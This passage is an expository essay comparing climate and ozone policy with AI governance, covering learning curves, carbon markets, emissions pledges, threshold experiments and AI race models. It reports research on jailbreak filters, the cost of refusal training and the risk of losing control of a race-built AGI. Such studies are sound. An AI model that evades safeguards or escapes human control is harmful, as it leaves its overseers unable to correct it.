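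Dugoua tested whether the treaty led companies to develop substitutes. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987, the number of patents mentioning the substitutes was low and flat. Afterwards it rose by 400% relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave an increase of about 135%.

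Many European producers suspected at the time that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. If it had, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed, because companies would have hurried to protect their inventions, but her data show a gradual rise. Consumer pressure does not explain the rise well either, since patents grew about as much for replacements that are not used in consumer goods. However, the data run to 1992, so the estimate probably includes the effects of the stricter 1990 targets and an American tax on CFCs that began the same year.

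Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on profit. The loss of the spray-can market had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so there would be fewer competitors and higher margins, and DuPont had more research experience than most of its rivals. A treaty also suited DuPont better than an American law, which would have left foreign producers free to keep making CFCs.

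This profit depended on regulation. The companies expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few customers would have paid that while CFCs were still available. Not everything went as DuPont planned. Electronics manufacturers had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based cleaning or to boards that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and restricted some of the substitutes.

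Falkner argues that companies' choices about which chemicals to develop influenced what governments asked for next, and objects to accounts in which governments set a standard and companies simply adapt. DuPont invested in hydrofluorocarbons and also in HCFCs, which damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Its British rival ICI moved more decisively to hydrofluorocarbons. American and European governments then began to disagree about how soon to restrict HCFCs.

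A cheap substitute evidently did not have to exist before governments agreed to limit CFCs, but a plausible one probably did. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, and the open questions were whether they were toxic, how to produce them in large quantities and how to redesign equipment to use them. Buyers could also afford an expensive substitute, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In Dugoua's account, a modest but binding target led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and allowed governments to agree on a stricter target.

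### How solar power became cheap

Solar panels and batteries are the best-known substitutes for fossil fuels. Their costs have followed a learning curve, which means that cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output doubles. If the first cost is C₀ and the fraction is L, the cost after n doublings is

C = C₀ × (1 − L)ⁿ.

The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide at the end of 2010 and about 1,860 at the end of 2024, an increase of about five and a half doublings. Over the same period, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90%, to 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Solving 0.1 = (1 − L)^5.5 gives a learning rate L, the fractional fall in cost per doubling, of about 34%.

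The long-run rate for the panels alone is nearer 20%, which would have cut costs by about 70%. Cheaper finance, larger plants and better installation account for much of the difference. If these rates held, one more doubling would bring the cost to between 2.8 and 3.4 cents. They may not hold, because a learning curve describes a correlation. Higher output lowers costs, but it is also partly a result of lower costs, and some improvements would have come with time anyway.

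Early doublings of solar capacity are cheap. Going from 1 gigawatt to 2 takes one gigawatt of new panels, whereas doubling today's capacity would take almost two thousand. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed solar owners a price well above the market rate for twenty years. Taxpayers and electricity customers in the two countries paid for panels while they were still expensive. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand, and prices fell for buyers everywhere. China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay comparing climate campaigning with AI safety.

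Falling costs can end a collective-action problem without a treaty. In the example of 100 countries, a cut in pollution cost the country making it 3.5 and brought each country a benefit of 1. If the cost fell by 20% with each doubling, six doublings would reduce it to 0.92. Each country would then gain by cutting pollution, whatever the others did. A few countries with their own reasons to subsidise the technology could pay for most of the early doublings.

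### Replacing fossil fuel or adding to it

Cheap clean power has replaced fossil fuel in some places. Coal supplied about two fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country closed its last coal power station in 2024. Worldwide, the change is much smaller. The research group Ember found that in the first half of 2025, solar and wind generation grew by more than electricity demand did, and fossil generation fell by 0.3%. Until then, clean power had mostly slowed the growth of fossil generation.

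Electricity is also only part of energy use. The Global Carbon Project, which tracks emissions, projected a record 38.1 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide for 2025. Batteries are extending the substitution to vehicles. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with more than $1,000 in 2010. But the owner of a coal plant has already paid for it and can keep running it for little more than the price of coal. Cheaper energy also encourages people to use more. The ozone treaty, by contrast, required the switch to substitutes instead of leaving it to buyers.

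### The safety tax

For AI, a substitute might be a different kind of system. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which is valuable to biologists, but it cannot write malware or carry out a plan. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events but would not act in the world to pursue goals. It would have to compete with agents that act for their users, which many customers want to buy.

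A developer could also keep the general-purpose model and make it safer. Researchers call the performance, money or time lost this way the safety tax, or alignment tax. In the prisoner's dilemma between two firms, each gained 1 by pressing on, whatever the other did. If the safety tax is very small, the gain from pressing on may be less than what a firm expects to lose from accidents, lawsuits and departing customers, in which case caution is in the firm's own interest.

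Some safety methods have also made models more useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgments of which answers were better. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had this training to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used in its original training. The method lowered scores on some standard tests, but mixing in some of the original training material reversed most of the drop.

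Filters against misuse now need less compute. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A version the company described in January 2026 added only about 1% to compute. Other developers can copy a published method, much as other countries could buy the solar panels that German customers had helped to make cheap.

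The tax can also be large. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained a step-by-step reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Its accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 7 percentage points with one set of training examples and by about 31 with another, which consisted of curt refusals and made the model much safer. The difference suggests that better training data can reduce the loss of accuracy, though in this case the set that caused the smaller loss also gave less protection.

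These figures all concern models that follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. They do not show what it would cost to make sure a highly capable agent has no harmful aims of its own, because researchers do not yet have a reliable method for doing this. DuPont could estimate the price of a substitute in 1980 because it knew which molecules it would have to make.

### When the capability is the hazard

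Chemists could separate what made CFCs useful from what made them harmful. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, damages ozone because it contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which still cools but does not harm ozone. Electricity is likewise the same product whether it comes from coal or sunlight.

It may not be possible to separate the benefits of general AI capability from its harms. A model that can find software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. A model that can plan and carry out a long research project can also pursue a harmful goal over a long period. Removing these abilities to prevent the harm would also remove the benefits. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's expected benefits are large, which makes restraint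 harder to argue for.

The objection is weaker for uses that do not need general capability. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays does not need one that can also write code, so narrower systems could be substituted one use at a time, as the ozone treaty's members did when they replaced CFCs. Some of the danger also depends on what a system can access and whether anyone checks its actions, and a developer can limit access and add checks without making the model less capable.

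But narrow tools might not replace general ones. A general model can use AlphaFold as a tool, so a better narrow program may make the general model more valuable. Companies could adopt every safe alternative and still compete to build the most capable general system, just as the world has added solar panels while burning more fossil fuel. For uses that require general capability, a limit would mean giving up some of the benefit, and developers would have to accept that loss with no substitute to sell.

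## What pledges and carbon prices have done to emissions

Before clean energy was cheap, using less fossil fuel meant an economic loss. Governments have promised one another to cut emissions anyway, charged polluters for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making imports from countries with weaker rules. Of these measures, the promises cover the most countries but have the weakest record of reducing emissions.

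### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding limits for industrialised countries, which together promised to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but it set none for developing countries. American politicians objected that China could go on burning coal while the United States limited its emissions. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) blames overly optimistic negotiators who failed to consider what legislators at home would accept.

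Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. But countries negotiated the next period's targets themselves, and any of them could leave. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty. Countries that stayed out lost no trade, so Kyoto lacked the incentive that Barrett considers essential to a self-enforcing treaty.

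Perlo writes that many countries fell short of their targets. But Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, report that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their limits, and those nine covered the excess with credits bought from elsewhere. Together, the 36 emitted much less than their combined limit. However, a large part of that surplus came from the former Soviet bloc, where industry had collapsed before the treaty existed, so high compliance is poor evidence that Kyoto changed much.

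### Paris and the emissions gap

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each choose its own target. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their pledges. The shared aim is to limit warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to 1.5°C if possible.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up the pledges every year and compares the total with the cuts needed. Its October 2026 report put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. The figures below come from the report's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

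| Cut in world emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100, after exceeding it | 18% | 45% |

The pledges would therefore achieve between a quarter and a third of the 2035 cut needed for 1.5°C. Even if countries kept them in full, warming would still reach 2.6°C this century, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

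One reason is that a country can meet its pledge by promising little. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, summarising the report in a thread, wrote that countries on track to meet their pledges had typically set targets that allowed much higher emissions than current trends would produce (Rogelj, 2026). Over the past decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries but rose by 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others.

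The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. According to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming*, UNEP's previous report had lowered its projection of warming by about 0.3°C, but a third of this came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the withdrawal to cancel about another 0.1°C. That left an improvement of roughly 0.1°C from a full round of new pledges.

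UNEP nevertheless credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections over ten years, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. The slowdown coincides with the agreement, but solar power also became much cheaper in those years, partly because of subsidies that predate the agreement. Nearly every country joined, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members to help them measure the agreement's effect.

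### A permit market with two firms

A government can also put a price on emissions. Under emissions trading, it caps total emissions and issues a matching number of permits. Companies must hand in one permit for each tonne they emit, and they may buy and sell permits.

Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes and receive 70 permits, so together they must cut 60 tonnes. Each tonne costs more to cut than the last. After a firm has cut q tonnes, the next one costs about q dollars for firm A and 5q dollars for firm B. The total cost of cutting q tonnes is then q²/2 dollars for A and 5q²/2 dollars for B.

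| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | Cuts 30 tonnes for $450 | Cuts 50 tonnes for $1,250 |
| **Firm B** | Cuts 30 tonnes for $2,250 | Cuts 10 tonnes for $250 |
| **Cost of A's last tonne** | $30 | $50 |
| **Cost of B's last tonne** | $150 | $50 |
| **Total cost of cuts** | $2,700 | $1,500 |

Without trading, B pays $150 to cut its last tonne and A pays $30. Both gain if A cuts one more tonne and sells B the spare permit at a price in between. They keep trading until the last tonne costs each of them $50, and the regulator does not need to know which firm can cut more cheaply. B has then bought 20 permits for $1,000, and its total spending falls from $2,250 to $1,250. A spends $1,250 on cuts but earns $1,000 from permits, so its net cost falls from $450 to $250.

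A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would produce the same cuts as a cap under which permits trade at $50. If conditions then change, total emissions can change under the tax, while under the cap only the permit price does. A new firm must buy its permits from someone else, so the cap holds total emissions steady whichever firms make up the industry. This makes a cap well suited to a process that no one directs. The drawback is that a firm that cuts more than it has to doesn't lower the total if it sells its spare permits, because the buyer can then emit more.

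### What carbon prices achieved

The European Union opened its permit market in 2005. Emissions from the plants it covers have since fallen by about 47%, according to Christoph in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The market caused only part of that fall, since Europe also subsidised renewable power and went through a deep recession.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined studies that tried to isolate the effect of a carbon price. They screened 16,748 articles, partly with machine learning, and kept 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. The studies contained 483 estimates, mostly for the early years of each scheme. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4%, and the reduction was statistically significant for 17 of the 21 schemes.

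| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants in the north-eastern United States | $3 | −21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot markets | Under $8 | −13.1% |
| European Union | $20 | −7.3% |
| British Columbia | $18 | −5.4% |

The largest cuts occurred where permits were cheapest. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think that cuts cost less in China and that a low price may have signalled that the government was serious. The American scheme began around the time shale gas became cheap and started to displace coal. Within a single scheme, a higher price should still lead to larger cuts. Studies of fuel use find that a 1% rise in price reduces consumption by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run.

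The quality of the studies is a greater concern. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged 46% of them to have a medium or high risk of bias, and found signs that striking results were more likely to be published. Only about 30% of the estimates had adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. When the researchers used only those estimates, the average emissions reduction fell to 6.8%.

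Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They kept only estimates that passed the tests for both bias and power, which left 13 schemes with a significant reduction. They then questioned the power test, which assumed a true effect of 10.4%. If the true effect is half that, only 14% of all the estimates have adequate power, rather than 34%. When they instead used each scheme's own average as its true effect, the American scheme and the eight Chinese ones remained. The Chinese schemes share one pooled estimate, so these nine schemes provide two separate findings.

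The European scheme dropped out because the studies of it were too weak under this test, but Piseddu and colleagues stress that the same noise means no one can claim that carbon pricing does not work. *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions*, a 2024 analysis of 121 countries between 1971 and 2016, offers some independent support. In those countries, stricter climate policy went with lower emissions. For the richer and major emerging economies, a one-standard-deviation rise in an index of policy strictness reduced emissions per person by about 1.5% at first and 6% in the long run. Past carbon prices were low and probably cut emissions by several percent. Much higher prices might do more, but few researchers have been able to study them.

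### Searching for large falls in emissions

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) looked for sudden falls in emissions and then for policies that might explain them, whereas most evaluations start with a policy and look for its effect. The study estimated how emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport in 41 countries would normally change with income, population and weather. It then used a computer to search for sudden falls that these factors and a comparison group of countries could not explain. It found 69, averaging 19.4%. Of these, 63 occurred close in time to at least one policy in a database of about 1,500 adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

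About 70% of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs coincided with a fall of about 32% when combined with other measures, but only 13% on their own. Taxation, which in this study includes permit markets, was the exception and did about as well alone as in combination. It is hard, for example, to credit one measure for the sharp fall in Britain's power-sector emissions in 2015 and 2016. The government had set a minimum carbon price in 2013, but it also tightened air pollution rules, supported renewable power and announced that it would phase out coal power.

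Some of the matches are probably coincidence. With 1,500 policies spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector of each country had a new or stricter policy about every three years on average. Stechemesser and colleagues allowed up to two years between a policy and a fall in emissions, so many falls would have matched a policy even if it had no effect. The method also misses small effects. Michael Grubb, an energy economist, objected in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that a search for large breaks overlooks thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative effect.

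Later work has tested the method more than the findings. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) applied a new statistical technique to emissions from European road transport, where Koch and colleagues had found ten falls of between 8% and 26%. It detected many of the same large falls, with some differences. *Effective climate policies for major emission reductions of ozone precursors* (2025) used a similar approach for pollutants that form ozone near the ground, so it did not check the carbon results.

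Carbon prices and mixtures of policies both worked better in some places than in others. Stechemesser and colleagues found no large fall in emissions linked to pricing in the electricity sector of developing countries, and the OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes such failures partly to prices that were too low. Past successes are also small compared with the cuts needed. If all 41 countries achieved one average-sized fall in every sector before 2030, they would close 26% of the emissions gap UNEP estimated in 2022.

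### Charging outsiders at the border

A carbon price in one country can push emissions to countries with weaker policies (leakage), and it does not stop other countries from free-riding. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price form a club and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, only agreements that required very small cuts were stable. With a tariff of a few percent, most regions joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not keep every region in the club. This may be because, as in the two-firm example, the total cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the price. A price four times as high then costs a member sixteen times as much, while the tariff costs an outsider no more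 than before.

The EU's border carbon charge, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. It applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and depends on the carbon dioxide released in making them. If making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and an EU permit to emit one tonne costs €75, the full charge is €150. If the exporter's government collects €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the EU deducts €60 and charges €90. A foreign government can therefore introduce a carbon price and keep money that would otherwise go to Europe, at no extra cost to exporters on their European sales.

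European producers receive many of their permits free, and the EU reduces the charge on imports to match. In 2026 the charge on goods from a foreign plant that only meets the EU's benchmark for clean production is 2.5% of the full amount, or €3.75 in the example. This share rises to 100% in 2034. Under rules adopted in 2025, importers will not pay for their 2026 imports until February 2027, when they start buying certificates.

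Any effect the EU's charge has had so far comes from anticipation of it. In 2025 China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create its own. Both had been preparing carbon markets before the EU adopted the charge, though it may have hastened their decisions. The charge also applies only to goods sold in Europe, so a steelmaker can send the output of its cleanest plant there and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus's tariff, by contrast, would apply to all of an outsider's exports to the club.

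### Pledges about AI

International AI summits have produced promises like the Paris climate pledges, but with less reporting. Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

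Perlo compares these summits with the UN climate conferences, which took 21 rounds to reach an agreement whose central promises are still voluntary. He wants governments to start drafting binding AI agreements before experts agree about the danger, as climate negotiators did in Berlin in 1995, so that a text is ready if the risks become concrete.

Having a treaty text ready would save time, but the Kyoto Protocol was binding and still failed to restrain the largest emitters. Perlo acknowledges that AI differs in that a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control most advanced development. Fewer parties should make bargaining easier, but those two countries also see AI as a matter of national security, which gives each a stronger reason to keep its freedom of action than it had at Kyoto.

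Companies write their own safety frameworks, as countries write their own Paris pledges, so both can make their promises easy to keep. Rogelj's observation about countries suggests judging a framework by whether it has stopped a company from doing something it would otherwise have done, rather than by compliance alone. If a company delays a profitable model because of its own rules, that is stronger evidence that the rules constrain it than if they had never required a delay.

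AI pledges also lack a common unit. UNEP can add up climate pledges and publish the shortfall because every country counts emissions in tonnes. Promises to test models, protect them from theft or report incidents can't be added up this way, and nobody knows what total would be enough. A yearly shortfall figure, the Paris Agreement's most dependable product, would therefore be hard to reproduce for AI.

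### Permits for computing power

In his article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes issuing permits for compute, which cloud companies already meter and bill for. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute in each period, and auction tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better ones would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and rising penalties would make evasion more expensive than compliance. The auction money could pay for auditors and safety research in poorer countries.

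Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute and a permit costs $1 million. A developer with strong safeguards might need 0.8 permits per unit and pay $80 million, while one with weak safeguards might need 1.5 and pay $150 million. The second developer would gain by spending up to $70 million to earn the strong rating, even if none of its rivals did the same, whereas voluntary pledges create no such reward.

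But the ratings also determine how much compute the cap allows. A thousand permits cover 667 units of compute if every developer has the weak rating and 1,250 if every developer has the strong one. Companies would have good reason to press for generous ratings, and a government that wanted its developers to win a race might willingly grant them. The EU's carbon market had a similar problem at first, when governments issued too many permits and the price collapsed. Tightening the cap fixed the problem, but only after several years.

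Trading compute permits could increase the danger even if total compute stayed the same, a difficulty that carbon markets do not have. A tonne of carbon has the same effect on the climate whichever firm emits it, so carbon permits can safely go to whoever pays most. But if ten developers with 10 units of compute each sold their permits to one company, that company could train a much more capable model than any of the ten could, and the danger may depend mainly on the most capable model. A regulator could also limit the size of each training run, but that limit would then do much of what Christoph wants the market to do.

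Technical progress also weakens a compute cap. If developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, the cap allows more dangerous models every year unless the regulator keeps lowering it. A carbon cap does not have this problem, because it still limits the damage to the climate when a steelmaker learns to produce more steel per tonne of carbon dioxide. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers could split their work into pieces too small to count, but he maintains that imperfect pricing is better than none. The carbon evidence modestly supports that view, since even cheap permits seem to have reduced emissions somewhat.

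Carbon trading gives less support to an international market in compute permits. European countries trade carbon permits under laws that courts can enforce against their companies. No court has that power over both American and Chinese developers, and if only one of the two countries capped compute, it could lose training runs to the other. Permits would allocate compute efficiently under a limit, but governments would first have to agree on the limit.

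### Whether climate offers usable lessons

Some people who work on climate policy find the comparison with AI accurate but of little use. They think it mostly shows how hard it is to coordinate when the danger is uncertain and politics is divided, without showing what to do differently. Defenders of the comparison have replied with proposals to legally require specific capability tests before a model is released, to penalize leaving an AI agreement, and to work through the political contacts that climate campaigners have built over decades.

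The case for penalizing countries that leave an agreement is the best supported. The ozone treaty cut off trade with outsiders and eventually gained every country as a member, whereas Canada left Kyoto and the United States left Paris without penalty. Under an AI agreement, a country that left could lose access to members' markets, or its companies could become liable for harm their models cause abroad. Either penalty would have to be large enough to deter a leading AI power from leaving, and Nordhaus's results suggest that the size needed would grow quickly as the agreement required more restraint.

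Legally binding tests would give regulators something more specific to enforce than a promise to be careful, but the defenders concede that a test can become outdated soon after it becomes law because models improve so fast. Political contacts might get an AI proposal a hearing sooner, but they do not remove a government's reasons to let other countries bear the cost. Climate campaigners have had access to parliaments for decades, and current policies still lead to 2.8°C of warming.

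## When a shared danger makes cooperation self-interested

Climate damage grows a little with every tonne of carbon dioxide, so no single country's emissions determine the outcome, and each country can leave the effort to others. The incentives would change if everyone knew the level of carbon dioxide beyond which disaster would strike. A country whose emissions would take the world past that level could no longer free-ride, because it would bring the disaster on itself.

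### How a threshold changes the game

In the earlier free-riding example, each of ten countries lost 5 by restraining itself and brought each of the ten a benefit of 1. Now suppose every country loses 10 in a catastrophe unless all ten restrain themselves.

| Other countries holding back | Payoff to a country that holds back | Payoff to a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | −10 |
| 5 | −9 | −5 |
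| 9 | 5 | −1 |

If any other country refuses, the catastrophe happens anyway and holding back leaves a country 4 worse off. If all nine others hold back, the tenth gets 5 by joining them and −1 by refusing, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The ozone treaty's trade ban had a similar effect, but governments had to devise and impose that penalty. When the threshold is known, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". But if each country lost less than 4 from the catastrophe, refusing would still be the better choice.

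Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They gave each student in a group of six €40. Over ten rounds, the players paid into a joint account with a target of €120, or €20 each if they contributed equally. They kept whatever they had left if the group reached the target, but otherwise risked losing all of it.

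| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Player keeps by giving €20, if the group succeeds | Player expects to keep by giving nothing, if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, failing to reach the target was reasonable. The six players could expect to keep €216 in total if nobody gave anything, but only €120 if they met the target. At 90%, meeting the target was worth five times as much to each player as giving nothing, yet half the groups still failed. The players could not talk to one another, and in a stag hunt, doubt about whether the others will contribute is enough to make a player hold back money.

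### Not knowing where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of a game. Players first announced non-binding targets and pledges. Each player could then buy ten chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

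Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, one player gave far less than promised. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. In a third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the average pool fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. In the fourth version, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, and the groups did about as badly.

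The difference comes from how much a player loses by withholding the last chip. Withholding a €1 chip saves the player €0.95, because the chip would have paid back €0.05. If the threshold is 150 and the pool would otherwise hold exactly 150, withholding the chip costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the pool would otherwise hold 200, withholding it raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, for an expected loss of €0.15. With the uncertain threshold, each player therefore gains by giving less, but the group saves only €0.50 and loses an expected €1.50.

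Withholding a chip costs a player an expected €15 divided by the width of the range, which exceeds €0.95 only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students. The average threshold was always 150.

| Threshold | Expected cost of withholding the last chip | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
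|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None for certain, 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so the two papers probably share those groups. The middle rows contain the new evidence. Some groups succeeded when the range was 10 chips wide, but none did when it was 20, and narrowing it from 100 to 30 didn't help any group succeed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that players still cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if its location is uncertain, than when there is none.

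If players fail to cooperate because they don't know where the threshold is, they might pay to find out. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a computer model of 100 individuals who play in groups of eight and tend to copy whoever earns more. Contributing cost a tenth of an individual's money. When learning the threshold cost a hundredth, groups succeeded more often at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, they succeeded less often. Information helps an individual only if it changes their decision, and in this model it is never worth more than the cost of a contribution.

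When buyers shared what they had learned, one informed member could coordinate a whole group, and cooperation began at lower levels of risk. But others then had less reason to buy the information themselves, so knowledge of the danger became another common good that people could free-ride on. False reports that the threshold was zero also reduced success, especially when they came from the best-connected individuals, though groups recovered once the false sources were gone. The model assumes that a buyer learns the threshold exactly, but real research usually only narrows the range of possible values. In the 2014 experiment, narrowing the range did not help groups succeed until it was very small.

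The experiments test whether people respond to incentives as the theory predicts, and people mostly do. But the groups' success rates do not carry over to states or firms. The students decided alone, for a few tens of euros, and played the real game once, whereas governments answer to voters and industries and can threaten or pay each other. The students were identical, so 15 chips each was an obvious fair share, but countries have argued about fair shares of emissions cuts for decades. The students also believed the odds they were given. Climate negotiators agreed on a 2°C limit and then pledged too little to meet it, much like the groups with an uncertain threshold, but ordinary free-riding would explain that just as well.

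### Whether AI is a permanent dilemma

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe harming everyone does not give the same reason for restraint to developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to the essay, overfishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas and become stag hunts as the damage mounts. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, so there is less to gain from refusing to cooperate.

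The essay gives three reasons why AGI would remain a prisoner's dilemma. First, using an AI capability does not deplete it, and the leader may extend its lead. Second, the race may have a single decisive round, after which nobody can punish the winner. Third, outsiders can hardly see a rival's lead or the flaws in its safety work, whereas everyone can see a fishery collapse. The table below ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for player A, player B and humanity, in that order.

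| AGI | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

Both players therefore press on, which leads to the worst outcome for humanity. In the essay's long-run table for fishing and climate, every player ranks mutual restraint at 4 and pressing on alone at only 3.

The essay probably exaggerates the contrast. More than three decades of climate talks have not turned that dilemma into a stag hunt, and the threshold experiments suggest that worsening damage will not do so while the threshold's location is uncertain. AI developers also interact repeatedly, since they release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals do. The single-round game therefore describes at most the last stage of the race.

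The essay also gives a reason to doubt its own table. Pressing on alone deserves a 4 only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing leaves less time to learn how. If the winner is likely to lose control, the 4 may be closer to 1, which makes the game a stag hunt. But a company that believes it can control its system will still expect a 4. The essay therefore suggests that public demonstrations of powerful models failing in ways their makers did not intend could change such beliefs. Even recognizing the danger may not be enough to produce cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

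### Models of an AI race

Formal models can show how bad a catastrophe has to look before restraint is in a competitor's own interest. The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

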